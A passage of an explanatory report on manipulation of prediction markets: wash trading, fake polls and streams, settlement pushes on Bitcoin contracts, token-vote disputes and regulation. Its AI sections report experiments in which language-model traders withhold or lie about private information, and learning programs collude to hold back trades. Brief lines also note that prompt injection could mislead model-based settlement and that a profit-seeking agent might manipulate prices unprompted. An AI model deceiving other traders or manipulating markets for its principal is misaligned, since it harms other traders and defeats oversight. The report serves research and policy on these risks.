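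### Thin markets

Most election markets are much smaller than those on a presidential race. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) examined 7,466 markets on that year's US congressional elections, using data up to August 10. People had bet $133 million in total, but 87% of the markets had a volume below $10,000. On Kalshi, 50 of the 470 races accounted for 95% of the volume. On Polymarket, the only platform for which the group could identify wallets, 80% of the markets had 100 or fewer wallets.

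The group also looked at the order books of markets with less than $10,000 in volume. In 69% of those with current offers, a $100 trade would have moved the price by at least five cents. Those markets are about as thin as the formula-based market with b = $1,000, where pushing the price from 50% to 55% costs $105 and loses $5 on average. Advertising that reached even a few donors would probably cost more.

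Trading was also concentrated in a few wallets. The ten largest accounted for 17% of Polymarket's volume on these elections and placed bets on 91% of the seats, and the top 1% of wallets accounted for 68% of the volume. The true concentration could be higher, since one person can own several wallets. None of this proves manipulation, because large, active wallets may belong to skilled forecasters or to market makers whose offers make prices harder to move.

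The figures describe the markets three months before the vote. At the same point in 2024, traders had placed only 8% of their eventual bets, so many of these markets probably became deeper by election day. But donors and journalists were already using the prices in August, and an attacker who wants to make a candidate look viable gains most by acting early.

Platforms and publishers can reduce the risk. Smart and colleagues suggest considering limits on the size of trades or on each trader's total budget. PredictIt, an older US site, capped each person at $3,500 per market. A cap stops a large trader only if the platform can tell which accounts belong to the same person, and it also limits honest traders who want to correct a large error. News organisations could publish the average price over a day instead of the latest one. This would have nearly erased the InTrade spike, but it wouldn't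 help against the lasting distortions that Rasooly and Rozzi produced. They could also print beside each price how much money would move it by five points, so readers could see that a contract on a minor race deserves less trust than one on the presidency.

### Wash trading

Readers often judge a market by its trading volume, which is easy to fake. In wash trading, which US law prohibits, one party trades with itself or with partners to create the appearance of activity without taking a real position. A wash trade needn't move the price, but it can make a thin market look as if many people are trading in it. Polymarket's home page has ranked markets by their volume over the past 24 hours, so fake trades could also draw attention to a contract.

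Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, analysed every Polymarket trade from November 2022 to October 2025. Wash traders buy and quickly sell again, but so do honest market makers, so the researchers also considered whom each wallet traded with. They gave every wallet a starting score based on how often it closed its positions, then repeatedly averaged that score with the scores of its trading partners. Market makers mostly trade with ordinary customers, which lowers their scores, while wash traders mostly trade with one another and keep high ones. The method classifies trades between high-scoring wallets as probable wash trades.

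By this measure, wash trading made up nearly 25% of Polymarket's volume over the whole period. It peaked at almost 60% of weekly volume in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025, and rose back to about 20% in early October. The share was 45% in sports markets, 17% in election markets and 3% in cryptocurrency markets. The firm Chaos Labs had earlier estimated that wash trading made up around a third of volume in the 2024 presidential market, according to Fortune (2024).

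Nobody has a definitive list of wash trades to check these estimates against, but Sirolly and colleagues found supporting evidence, including money transfers between the suspected wallets and shared display names. Some clusters contained tens of thousands of wallets that traded almost entirely among themselves. These appear to be Sybil attacks, though probably not attempts to influence forecasts. Users expected Polymarket to issue a cryptocurrency token and reward people for past trading. Trading was free and the site didn't verify identities, so users could cheaply inflate their volume to seek a larger reward.

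Estimates that extend into 2026 are much lower, but they measure something different. Dubach counted only trades in which a wallet dealt with itself, or in which two wallets reversed a trade within about four minutes. In February and March 2026, these made up about 1% of volume in the median market and 22% in the worst. Qin and Yang report a median of zero in every category for the full period up to April 2026. That period includes the months when Sirolly and colleagues found the most wash trading, so a median of zero doesn't show that the practice has stopped. The typical market may have none while a few large ones have a great deal, and simple tests miss trades that pass through long chains of wallets. Polymarket phased in trading fees between January and March 2026, which should discourage wash trading because every fake trade now costs money.

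### When people stop trusting prices

An accurate market price can still be useless to people who suspect it is wrong. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, tested this in a laboratory. Each session had eight traders and four "managers", who played 14 rounds. In every round one of three states was true. Half the traders learned that one particular state was false, and the other half learned that a different state was false, so together they had enough information to identify the true one. They traded contracts on the three states for two minutes.

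The managers saw the prices of all the trades and then voted on a policy. Each manager earned 400 points if the chosen policy matched the true state, lost 400 if it did not, and earned 100 if the managers kept the status quo. Voting for a policy therefore made sense only if it had at least a 62.5% chance of being right. In about half the rounds, two of the traders were manipulators, who would earn 1,000 points if the managers chose a policy the manipulators knew was wrong.

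Without manipulators, the contract with the highest price matched the true state in more than 90% of rounds. With manipulators, it did so in 75% of rounds when everyone knew they were present, and in 68% when people knew only that there was a 50% chance they were present. This goes against the prediction that manipulators improve accuracy, but that prediction depends on traders buying more information and new traders entering the market to profit from a false price, and the experiment allowed neither.

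When there were no manipulators but the managers thought there might be, they gave up 37% of what they could have gained by using the prices. When manipulators were active, following the highest price would still have earned an average of about 200 points per round in the 75% case and about 144 in the 68% case, both better than the status quo. But managers often ignored the prices or voted against them, and earned less than the 100 points they would have received by disregarding the market altogether.

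Other experiments disagree about how well observers cope with manipulation. Oprea, Porter and colleagues, in *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, found that prices improved outsiders' forecasts even though traders had only partly pooled their information. When the researchers gave some traders a stake in those forecasts, those traders did try to manipulate prices. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) used a similar arrangement in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*. According to Choo and colleagues, prices in that study carried no information when manipulators were present, and inexperienced forecasters' predictions were negatively correlated with the truth.

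An outsider who sees only the price therefore can't easily tell when ignoring a market is wise and when it's a mistake. This helps an attacker who wants to discredit a platform, because a credible rumour of manipulation could stop people from using accurate prices even if the attacker never placed a bet.

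## How AI traders behave in prediction markets

Anyone who can trade more than once may profit from misleading a market, even without an outside stake. They can hide what they know, or trade the wrong way first and then take money from the people who followed. An AI agent could try this on thousands of contracts at once if it can plan several moves ahead and work out what other traders know. Experiments in 2026 suggest that agents readily conceal information but plan badly.

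### Waiting and bluffing

Under Hanson's logarithmic rule, a trader who can trade only once does best to move the price to their true belief. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues worked out in 2010 what changes when traders can trade more than once. *The Structure of Signals* (2012) explains that the best strategy then depends on how the traders' pieces of information relate to each other.

Suppose Ann and Ben each see the result of one fair coin flip, and a contract pays $1 if both coins show heads. The price starts at 25%, and the market maker's constant b is $1,000. Ann trades first, then Ben, then Ann again. Ann sees tails, so she knows the contract is worthless. Ben assumes her trades honestly reflect what she saw.

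| Ann's first move | What follows | Ann's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Sells until the price is almost zero | Ben has nothing to add | $288 |
| Does nothing | If Ben has heads, he moves the price to 50% and Ann then sells | $347 |
| Buys until the price is 50%, as if she had heads | If Ben has heads, he moves the price to 99% and Ann then sells | $1,897 |

The bluff costs Ann $405, but half the time she makes $4,605 by pushing the price back down from 99%. Ben wouldn't stay fooled for long, but once he suspects bluffs, he has to discount honest trades too, and the price takes longer to reflect what the two of them know.

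Bluffing is profitable here because the coins are independent and knowing one is worth much more to a trader who also knows the other. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues found that bluffing isn't profitable when traders hold information like two polls of the same electorate, which may have independent errors but point towards the same answer. This is roughly because a trader who delays lets the other one take most of the profit.

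Honest trading therefore depends on conditions that a platform can't count on. In *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, Ghoneim and Williamson (2012) identified three such conditions and designed markets that keep traders honest without them. These markets increase the sponsor's worst-case loss, and the researchers proved that a smaller increase would not be enough.

### Contracts whose price can't get stuck

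The economist Michael Ostrovsky proved in 2012 that, as long as a contract is "separable", its price eventually reflects everything the traders jointly know in every equilibrium, even if they bluff and delay.

A contract fails this test if its price can stay wrong because every trader, whatever they have seen, thinks it is right, even though their combined information would show otherwise. For example, suppose a contract pays if Ann's and Ben's coins match, and each sees only their own coin. Whether that coin shows heads or tails, each expects a match half the time, so neither has a reason to trade at 50%.

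The contract on two heads can't get stuck this way. Anyone with tails wants to sell at any price above zero. If nobody sells, both must have heads, and then buying is profitable. Contracts that pay in exactly one combination of facts are always separable. *Designing Informative Securities* (Chen, Ruberry and Vaughan, 2012) extended the theorem to markets with several contracts. It also showed that if the contracts are separable, traders who think only about their current trade will pool their information in a finite number of rounds.

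Ostrovsky's guarantee for strategic traders requires infinitely many rounds, as *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (2024) points out, but real markets close. It also assumes fully rational traders who want only trading profits, so it doesn't cover manipulators willing to lose money to hold a price up.

### Three AI traders and a puzzle

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether language models are rational enough for the theorem to apply. Three agents traded a contract on whether a company's profits would exceed a threshold. The answer depended on three facts, such as whether sales in country A had passed 1 million. Each agent knew only some of the facts, but together they had enough information to work out the answer. They started with £1,000 each and took turns trading against a logarithmic market maker for three, six or nine rounds.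 The prompt listed how far various trades would move the price, so they didn't have to calculate this.

All four versions of the contract were separable, but they required different amounts of reasoning. In the easy version, the contract paid if at least two of three facts, A, B and C, were true, and all three were. The first trader knew that A was true and should have moved the price to 75%. The second trader, knowing that B was true, could infer from that price that A was also true and move the price to 100%.

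In the very hard version, each trader knew the other two traders' facts but not their own, and the contract paid only if exactly two facts were true. All three were true, so the right price was zero. The reasoning should have gone as follows:

1. Trader 1 sees that B and C are true, can't tell whether A is, and sets the price at 50%.
2. Trader 2 sees that A and C are true, can't tell whether B is, and leaves the price at 50%.
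3. Trader 3 sees that A and B are true and asks what trader 2 would have done if C were false. Trader 1's price had already shown that B and C weren't both false. Trader 2 would therefore have known that B was true, counted exactly two true facts and moved the price to 100%. Since trader 2 didn't, C must be true, and trader 3 moves the price to zero.

Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets in January 2026 with eight models, including GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open-weight models. Eight teams each used three copies of one model, and four mixed models. In April, Galanis ran 576 more with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last two columns of the table show the share of markets whose final price was within ten points of the right answer.

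| Version | Contract pays if | Median probability on the right answer, all January teams | Close to right, four strongest January teams | Close to right, April teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | at least two facts are true (all are) | almost 1 | 66% | 81% |
| Medium | all three are true (one isn't) | almost 1 | 87% | 100% |
| Hard | all three are true (all are) | 0.73 | 44% | 51% |
| Very hard | exactly two are true (all are) | 0.50 | 22% | 17% |

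The newer models did better in every version except the very hard one, where they mainly became more cautious. The share of very hard markets that ended confidently wrong fell from 30% across all January teams to 10% in April, while the share that ended near 50% rose from 38% to 66%. A trader would prefer ending near 50% to being confidently wrong, but someone reading a price of 50% can't tell whether the traders failed to work out the answer or the event is a toss-up.

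People do no better. In earlier experiments, most human subjects managed no more than two steps of this kind of reasoning. The very hard version is a disguised form of a well-known logic puzzle about people who can see everyone's hat but their own. The models could describe that puzzle when Galanis asked them separately, yet none seemed to recognise it in the market. The experiment predates OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4, so the limit it found may already be out of date.

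### Secretive agents without a plan

Half the markets let agents post public comments, and every agent could leave private notes for its later turns. Galanis reports that agents hoarded information in 99% of markets, based only on their private notes being longer on average than their public comments (about 84 words against 40). One would expect that difference from anyone who explains a decision in private and then posts a remark about it.

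As a second, more informative measure, Galanis had Gemini 3 Flash classify each comment as revealing the agent's private fact, withholding it or lying about it. Agents concealed more in the three harder versions than in the easy one. After agents read a summary of earlier results, which included the finding that public comments made no difference to accuracy, the odds of a more deceptive comment were about 2.4 times as high.

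Telling agents to maximise their profit over all rounds, and to consider how their trades would affect other traders' beliefs, had no detectable effect on deception or on the accuracy of prices. Ostrovsky's theorem predicts no effect on accuracy, but the comments suggest a simpler explanation, that the agents couldn't plan. A trader loses nothing by being honest once it has made its last trade, yet the first two traders were hardly more open on their final turns. Openness rose instead in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the possible lengths of a market, even when the agents knew that the market would last nine rounds. These were always the third trader's turns, which makes the pattern harder to interpret, but no trader behaved as if it had counted its own remaining moves.

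A bluff like Ann's requires that kind of planning. The January models therefore seem unlikely to invent one, although an operator could write the plan for them. Galanis analysed comments only from those models, so the results provide little evidence of what the strongest current agents would do.

Galanis also tested starting prices of 30%, 50% and 70%, a rough test of whether agents correct a distorted price. The starting price had no detectable average effect, but the study had too little statistical power to find a moderate one. This result therefore doesn't outweigh the lasting distortions that Rasooly and Rozzi produced on Manifold.

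Most of the agents lost money, £46 on average, and Gemini 3 Flash was the only model to make a profit. An agent earned about £14 more for each point it gained on an index of general ability, and £11 less for each point added to its group's average. In *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026), GPT-4.1 nano, a small and older model, lost 2.8% when it traded on recordings of four Kalshi events, while a simple price-following formula gained 1.7%. Four events are too few to rank strategies. Still, the money weak agents lose may well give better-informed traders a reason to take part, as Hanson and Oprea hoped manipulators' losses would.

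### Collusion without communication

Other trading programs learn by trial and error and can acquire a strategy that nobody wrote. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies such programs in a simulated financial market, not a prediction market. In each period, two programs were given the true value of a new asset and chose how much of it to trade. The other participants were traders who bought and sold at random, investors who ignored news, and a market maker who set the price.

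The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a table of how much each action seems to be worth in each situation. After every trade the program updates one entry:

new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit just made + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation).

At first the programs mostly try actions at random. Later they nearly always choose the action with the highest estimate.

Two competing traders who know that an asset is underpriced would normally buy a lot of it, which would push the price towards its true value. If both buy less, the price stays too low and they make more money between them. The programs learned to hold back in this way without exchanging messages. When there was little random trading, their profits were about 10% above the competitive level, roughly three-quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made.

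When there was little random trading, the programs used the price to enforce collusion. They traded gently while prices moved moderately and aggressively after a sharp move, which eliminated the gains from breaking the collusion. Dou and colleagues confirmed this by adding artificial orders. A tiny disturbance had no effect, while larger ones triggered about two periods of aggressive trading. When the researchers hid the previous price from the programs, the collusion disappeared.

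When there was a lot of random trading, prices were too noisy for the programs to police each other, but they still avoided large trades because of a flaw in how they learned. If a large trade lost money through bad luck, the program lowered its estimate of that trade's value so much that it stopped trying large trades. Overestimates from good luck didn't last, because the program repeated the trade and corrected them. Both programs ended up making trades that were too small, and each profited because the other did the same.

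In either case the market became less liquid and its prices less informative. Adding more informed traders weakened the effect. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected that behaviour with no agreement or intent shouldn't be called collusion. That is a reasonable point about blame, which matters to a prosecutor, but someone who reads the price as a probability is misinformed whether or not the behaviour counts as collusion.

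The result fits some prediction markets much better than others. Polymarket runs contracts on whether Bitcoin will rise over the next five minutes, and these closely resemble the simulation's endless series of short-lived assets. An election contract settles once, so the same traders have few chances to learn each other's habits. Any informed newcomer can also profit by trading on information the others are holding back.

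Learning also took at least 20 million periods in the simulation, or about 190 years of five-minute contracts. This slowness offers limited protection, because firms can train programs on simulated markets first, and newer methods learn faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found that a more modern algorithm could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, though in a simulation of two firms selling products. Language-model agents don't learn through millions of trades, so neither result shows that they would collude.

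### How much of the trading is AI

AI agents trade on prediction markets. Finance Magnates' *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* describes Polystrat, an agent that trades on Polymarket around the clock for its user. Nobody has reliably measured how much of the trading such agents do, or how many of them work together.

The available figures measure automated trading. Bitquery's *How much of Polymarket is bots?* examined 1.65 billion trades by 2.3 million wallets. About one wallet in 200 placed orders in every hour of the day, and those wallets made more than 60% of the trades. In Polymarket's five-minute markets, the data company Dune counted 56 million trades from 6,189 bot addresses and 166,000 from 43,898 casual ones. *Polymarket Fast Markets Hit $2.3B Volume as Bots Dominate 5-Minute Crypto Bets* (Bishop, 2026) reports that automated traders accounted for 55% to 62%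 of the money traded in those markets.

Public trading records don't show whether an automated trader is a language model or a simple script. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) notes that public data don't label types of trading behaviour. Dune adds that people who bet with one tap through a messaging app produce trades that look just like a bot's. The claim by BlockEden.xyz (2026), a vendor, that AI agents account for over 30% of all prediction market volume therefore deserves little weight.

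Counting coordinated accounts is harder still. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Polymarket users placed fewer than 100 trades* found that 11% of 11,989 active accounts made at least 1,000 trades in six weeks, but one person may own several of those accounts. Outsiders can't count accounts on Kalshi at all, because its public trade reports carry no user identifier (*Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets*, 2026). The wallet clusters that Sirolly and colleagues found on Polymarket suggest common ownership but don't show whether an AI agent ran the wallets or whether the owner wanted to move a forecast. The exchanges could find out more by requiring operators to declare their AI agents and checking those declarations against account records.

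## Tampering with the event, the evidence or the settlement of a bet

The attacks described so far mostly distort forecasts. A bettor can also change the result that determines the payout, without manipulating the odds. Traders on the other side then lose money even if they judged the odds well.

There are three ways to do this. A bettor can act on the event or statistic that decides the contract, plant false evidence about it, or influence whoever declares the result. Someone who buys N contracts at a price p, and who can raise their chance of paying to q by spending C, expects to gain

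N × (q − p) − C.

Suppose a trader buys 10,000 contracts at 5 cents each. If tampering makes them 90% likely to pay $1 each, the trader expects to gain $8,500 minus the cost of the tampering. Liquidity makes a price harder to manipulate, but it also lets this attacker buy more contracts before the price rises.

Insider traders differ from manipulators because they exploit a fact without changing it. Some cases fit both descriptions because the trader knows the outcome and can also choose it. Michigan Public lists George Santos, a former congressman who bet against his own attendance at the State of the Union address, among the traders whom platforms caught in 2026.

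### Ten seconds of Bitcoin trading

Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute window is at least as high as at the start. Until August 2026, each of those prices was a single reading from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges. Chainlink takes medians at two stages, which protects against a few faulty data suppliers. It doesn't protect against someone who actually moves Bitcoin's price, because when the price changes on one large exchange, traders quickly move it on the others.

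In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) looked for bettors who did this just before the close. Their main sample runs from July 2025 to April 8, 2026, including 56 days after the contract's launch on February 12. They matched Polymarket's records for 16,073 windows with Bitcoin trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange.

In a typical window, people traded about 105,000 contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance. Although Binance is the larger market, moving its price can cost little, because a bettor only has to move it slightly for a few seconds and can sell the Bitcoin afterwards. Someone who buys $1 million of Bitcoin and sells it for 0.02% less loses $200, before fees.

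After the launch, one-sided trading on Binance in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about 50% relative to the rest of the window. The jump was 3.9 times as large in the 6% of windows where Polymarket traders still put the odds close to even. In those windows, about a quarter of the final price change reversed within ten seconds, compared with a tenth in the others. Prices don't usually bounce back after real news, so the reversal suggests that many of these trades were made for a reason other than news.

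Dai and colleagues identified the most suspicious windows by dividing the net amount of Bitcoin that traders bought or sold in the last ten seconds by the typical net amount in earlier ten-second periods of the same window. They labelled the top tenth of windows, those with a ratio of at least 16, as manipulated. The ratio doesn't depend on the contract's price or the result. The labelled windows were more common overnight and at weekends, when it takes less money to move Bitcoin's price.

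The table shows how often the less likely side won, first in the main sample and then after Polymarket changed its settlement rule in August.

| Price of the favourite shortly before the close | Main sample, late push against the favourite | Main sample, normal windows | New rule, late push against the favourite | New rule, normal windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 cents | 65% | 41% | 24% | 46% |
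| 60–70 cents | 68% | 29% | 16% | 33% |
| 70–80 cents | 54% | 18% | 23% | 24% |
| 80–90 cents | 54% | 9% | 12% | 13% |
| 90 cents or more | 34% | 1% | 2.5% | 2% |

A large late trade moves the price whatever its motive, so the main-sample figures don't prove intent by themselves. Dai and colleagues reject one innocent explanation, that market makers who had sold contracts were buying Bitcoin to hedge. They argue that a market maker has almost no risk to hedge once one side is over 90% likely to win, yet late pushes reversed the expected outcome in a third of those windows. A market maker would also buy gradually as its risk grew, but this trading came in a single burst at the end.

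The researchers then labelled a wallet a manipulator if it had traded in at least five suspicious windows and made at least $2,000 in them. They found 821 such wallets among about 243,000. These wallets gained $8.2 million in the suspicious windows and roughly broke even in the other windows. Market makers lost $0.6 million in the suspicious windows, and everyone else, mostly retail traders, lost $7.6 million.

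These sums are less certain than the effect on outcomes. The wallets were selected for their profits, so they were bound to look successful, and traders who had merely been lucky would also break even elsewhere. The sums also leave out fees and anything the owners lost on Binance. They don't show whether AI agents ran the wallets, since a simple script can manage the precise, round-the-clock timing required.

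Ordinary buyers can lose even when nobody manipulates the price. In the researchers' model, Bitcoin dealers know that a late purchase may come from a manipulator, so they raise their prices less after one. Contracts that pay if Bitcoin rises then pay out less often. In one example, a buyer pays 50 cents for a contract with a 47% chance of paying $1.

Dai and colleagues recommend longer contracts or settlement on an average price. Over a longer period, Bitcoin is more likely to move too far from its starting price for a small push to change the outcome. On Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract, late trading rose by only about 7%, and the price change didn't reverse.

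On July 30, a month after the first version of the paper appeared, Polymarket announced that it would stop settling bets on single price readings. Since August 14 it has used the average price over 60 seconds, so a push confined to the last ten seconds moves the settlement price only a sixth as much. After the change, late pushes no longer helped the less likely side. The 921 wallets that met the manipulator test in the 79 days before the switch had made $7.4 million in suspicious windows, and they made $8,000 in the 79 days after the new rule took full effect. Wallets that had won by luck would also have made less in the second period, so the win rates in the table are better evidence. The researchers found little sign that bettors had adapted by spreading their pushes over the full minute.

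### Half a million artificial streams

Many contracts depend on a statistic that a company publishes, and people may be able to inflate it without trading. In late June 2026, daily US plays of Malcolm Todd's song "Earrings" on Spotify rose by about 70% overnight, taking the song to the top of the chart. CBS News' *Spotify removes streams of No. 1 song after suspicious Kalshi bets* (2026) reports that Spotify removed streams that it said didn't come from genuine listeners.

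Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify slashes streams of hit song after suspicious activity* (2026) puts the number at more than 500,000 and says the song fell back to fourth place. Kalshi had already used the inflated figures to pay out a market, with around $3 million in trading, on June's top song in the US. Nobody has suggested that Todd or his team took part.

Kalshi traders had given the song about a 2.5% chance in the preceding week, according to PYMNTS's *Kalshi Probes Trading Spike After Spotify Detects Song Chart Manipulation*. It estimates that people who bet on the song that week made about 20 times their stake. (A contract bought for exactly 2.5 cents would return 40 times its price, so some of them presumably paid more.)

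It is much less clear who was responsible. *Kalshi Trader Accuses Others of Manipulating Spotify Charts With Fake Streams* (Bland, 2026) notes that nobody had confirmed whether Kalshi traders ran the bots. Nothing in the reporting suggests that AI was involved. *Spotify Removes Fraudulent Streams Amid Suspicious Kalshi Bets* (Gil, 2026) describes artificial streams as the work of bots or scripts, which don't need AI to play one song repeatedly.

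Gil reports that another trader, Caleb Davies, called the jump suspicious before Spotify acted. Davies has made more than $1 million on prediction markets and follows music charts closely. He put the odds of the jump happening by chance at 1 in 77 octillion. That figure assumes daily changes follow a bell curve, which greatly understates how often songs suddenly become popular, but his suspicion was correct. Traders with money at stake have a reason to check the data as well as to correct wrong prices.

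Their vigilance came too late because Kalshi paid out before Spotify had finished checking. Exchanges could delay payouts until the publisher of a statistic confirms it, though honest winners would also have to wait. A Spotify source told The Hollywood Reporter that the company would add checks before publishing its charts.

### An invented poll

False evidence can reach whoever settles a bet, as the inflated chart did. It can also reach other traders, and a bettor can sell to them before they discover the truth.

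In August 2026, an unknown firm called Median Strategies published three invented election polls. One showed Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass about 12 points ahead of councilmember Nithya Raman. Another showed Francesca Hong leading David Crowley by 23 points in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, which Crowley won by half a point, according to Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026). The third showed Nevada governor Joe Lombardo with a five-point lead.

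*What to know about the fake election poll numbers shared and retracted* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026) traces how the Los Angeles figures spread. Bass's campaign promoted them on social media as evidence of momentum, the *California Post* reported them, and accounts that collect polls shared them. The firm admitted the deception after a *Los Angeles Times* reporter investigated. *The Guardian* later identified the firm's creator as Rahil Prakash, a 21-year-old recent graduate. Prakash called the project a social experiment and denied betting on the races.

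The New York Times and FiftyPlusOne, which both collect polls, had been more careful. They left out Median's polls because the firm hadn't answered their questions or said who ran it. Mary Radcliffe, FiftyPlusOne's head of research, conceded that the firm could have invented plausible answers. A language model makes that easier, so publishers will probably need evidence they can confirm with someone else, such as the company that supplied the voter list.

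Peoples and colleagues report that a Kalshi contract on Bass rose from about 63 cents to 65 within fifteen minutes of Median's post. On Polymarket, where a typical trade on the race had until then been under $10, around twenty accounts bought thousands of contracts on Bass six minutes after the post. The Wisconsin and Nevada polls had no visible effect on either platform.

Kalshi took this as a success. According to Michigan Public, its spokesman said that prices had barely reacted and called election markets "a filter for misinformation", because traders who act on bad information lose money. The small rise in Los Angeles supports that view to some extent, but the Wisconsin result doesn't, because Hong was already the clear favourite when the poll appeared. Traders had little reason to act on a false poll that confirmed what they already believed, whether or not they could recognise it as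 fake.

The argument about losses also doesn't account for when the manipulator sells. David Dayen, executive editor of *The American Prospect*, compares the episode to a pump-and-dump scheme, in which a promoter buys a little-traded share, spreads false good news and sells before the truth comes out, leaving the buyers with the losses. Dayen notes that the Polymarket contract on Bass rose from 61 cents the day before the poll to a peak of 70 cents four days later, before the *Los Angeles Times* exposed the poll. Someone who bought and sold at those prices would have made 15%.

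The poll may have caused only part of that rise, since other campaign news was arriving too. A market with so few traders also limits the profit, because selling a large holding would push the price back down. Dayen goes too far in claiming that nobody would have any other motive for faking a poll, because a campaign could want publicity and a prankster could want attention.

Michigan Public reports that Kalshi examined Prakash's account and found no bets on these races, and that Polymarket found no account in Prakash's name. These findings make it less likely that Prakash profited, but Prakash could still have bet through an anonymous Polymarket wallet or a friend's account. The episode is better evidence that an invented poll can reach a mayor's campaign and a newspaper within days than that anyone made money from the poll.

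### When token holders declare the result

A computer can read Bitcoin's price, but many contracts require a judgement about what happened and what the wording means. Kalshi makes those decisions itself. Polymarket's international site has relied on UMA, a separate cryptocurrency project whose token holders vote on disputed outcomes. In 2025 the process worked as follows:

1. Someone proposed an answer and put down a deposit, usually $750.
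2. If nobody objected within two hours, the market paid out.
3. After one objection, the process started again with a new proposal.
4. After a second objection, people who held UMA tokens voted in secret, with votes weighted by the number of tokens they had committed.

Voters on the winning side earned a reward, and the others lost a small part of their holdings. This system also pays people to agree with one another, and it has the weakness that peer prediction was invented to fix. A voter who expects the largest holders to choose "yes" earns the most by choosing "yes" too, regardless of the evidence. As in a market, extra accounts don't add influence, but one rich holder can have as much influence as thousands of small ones.

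Traders on Polymarket had bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April 2025. In March, the token holders settled the market as "yes", although the two countries had signed nothing. Critics alleged that one holder had used three accounts to cast 5 million tokens, about a quarter of the vote. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its own clarification of the rules, but refused refunds, saying the market hadn't failed.

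Other users denied that this was an attack. They said the large holders voted in almost every dispute, had no bets on the outcome and had voted for the answer they expected to win. If so, the vote could go wrong without anyone being corrupt.

UMA later allowed only an approved list of experienced users to propose answers. This should reduce careless proposals, but it doesn't address concentrated voting power. An attacker who only wants money can profit from taking control of a token vote once the potential winnings exceed the cost of control, and those winnings grow with the size of the market.

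Language models could take over some of this work. In 2025 UMA tested a bot that used one to suggest answers to Polymarket questions, although people could still dispute them. A model costs little to run and owns no tokens. If an exchange fixed the model and its instructions when a market opened, nobody could later switch to one more likely to rule in their favor. But planted articles could still mislead the model, as could prompt injection, which is text that the model follows as an instruction. The same model might also settle thousands of markets and repeat one mistake in many of them. A right of appeal to people with no stake in the market would help, if enough of them were willing to check.

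### Surveillance and US rules

The exchanges do most of the policing. NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026) describes a 16-person team at Polymarket led by Shana Bautista, a former FBI official. The team's system combines trading records with social media, campaign-finance filings and data from banks and cryptocurrency companies to produce hundreds of alerts a day. By late October, the team had investigated dozens of bets related to the US midterms. An anonymous source told NPR that Polymarket had referred at least two of these cases to the federal regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

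As an example of a suspicious pattern, Bautista described several new accounts pushing an election price in short bursts from the same device. Checking for such patterns can expose a single operator, human or AI, behind many accounts, as long as the accounts share some trace, such as a device. Bautista also said that her team had never worked a case in which it couldn't potentially identify the people involved. Outsiders can't verify that claim, and it doesn't cover schemes that never triggered an alert.

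Kalshi blocks campaign staff whose names appear in federal election filings. By July it said it had stopped dozens of them from trading on elections, though one staffer showed NPR records of trades that had got through. This screening helps against insiders, but it wouldn't stop a stranger who invents a poll or inflates a chart.

US law also restricts which contracts an exchange may list. They must be "not readily susceptible to manipulation", and CFTC staff reaffirmed in 2026 that this rule covers bets on events. Dai and colleagues argue that very short contracts on asset prices raise the concern behind the rule. Applying the rule to Polymarket is complicated because the company runs both a US-regulated exchange that checks identities and a much larger international one where people can trade anonymously.

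Ars Technica's *The US is betting on AI to catch insider trading* (2026) reports that the CFTC is looking for Americans who disguise their location to reach the international site. Its chairman, Michael Selig, said the agency was hiring and using AI to flag possible manipulation and decide when to subpoena a trader. NPR nevertheless judged in October that the agency had done little and left most of the work to the companies. Dayen worries that companies may reveal cases selectively. The best-known cases from 2026, such as a special forces soldier's bet on the operation to capture Venezuela's president, mainly involve inside information, so they offer little guidance on how regulators would treat tampering.

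Some critics want to ban election markets. Amanda Fischer of Better Markets, a group that campaigns for financial reform, told Michigan Public that existing law already prohibits them as contrary to the public interest, and that catching manipulators afterwards can't undo harm to an election. Kalshi answers that it operates under a federal licence. Levy reports that about half the states also have laws against betting on elections. Courts are considering whether states can enforce their gambling laws against the exchanges.

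AI agents would make manipulation cases harder to prove, because such cases depend on intent. If an agent told only to make money found that it could win its bets by making a burst of Bitcoin purchases, its principal's instructions would not mention the scheme. Records of the agent's reasoning and of what its principal saw could help show intent, if the operator kept them.

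## Community Notes and other systems that look for agreement across camps

X ranks Community Notes with a bridging algorithm, which rewards notes approved by people who usually disagree. X has no outcome to check raters against, and a simple majority vote would favour whichever side had more accounts. To exploit the algorithm, an attacker needs false accounts that appear to disagree with one another, which is harder than running many accounts that all vote the same way.

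Meta has adopted the same core method. According to *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), Meta's description of its version, the number of ratings a note needs depends on how many people who usually disagree find it helpful. TikTok and YouTube run similar programmes, and Polis uses its own measure of agreement between groups. Most of the evidence comes from X, which publishes its code and, after 48 hours, its ratings.

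### How the algorithm separates quality from viewpoint

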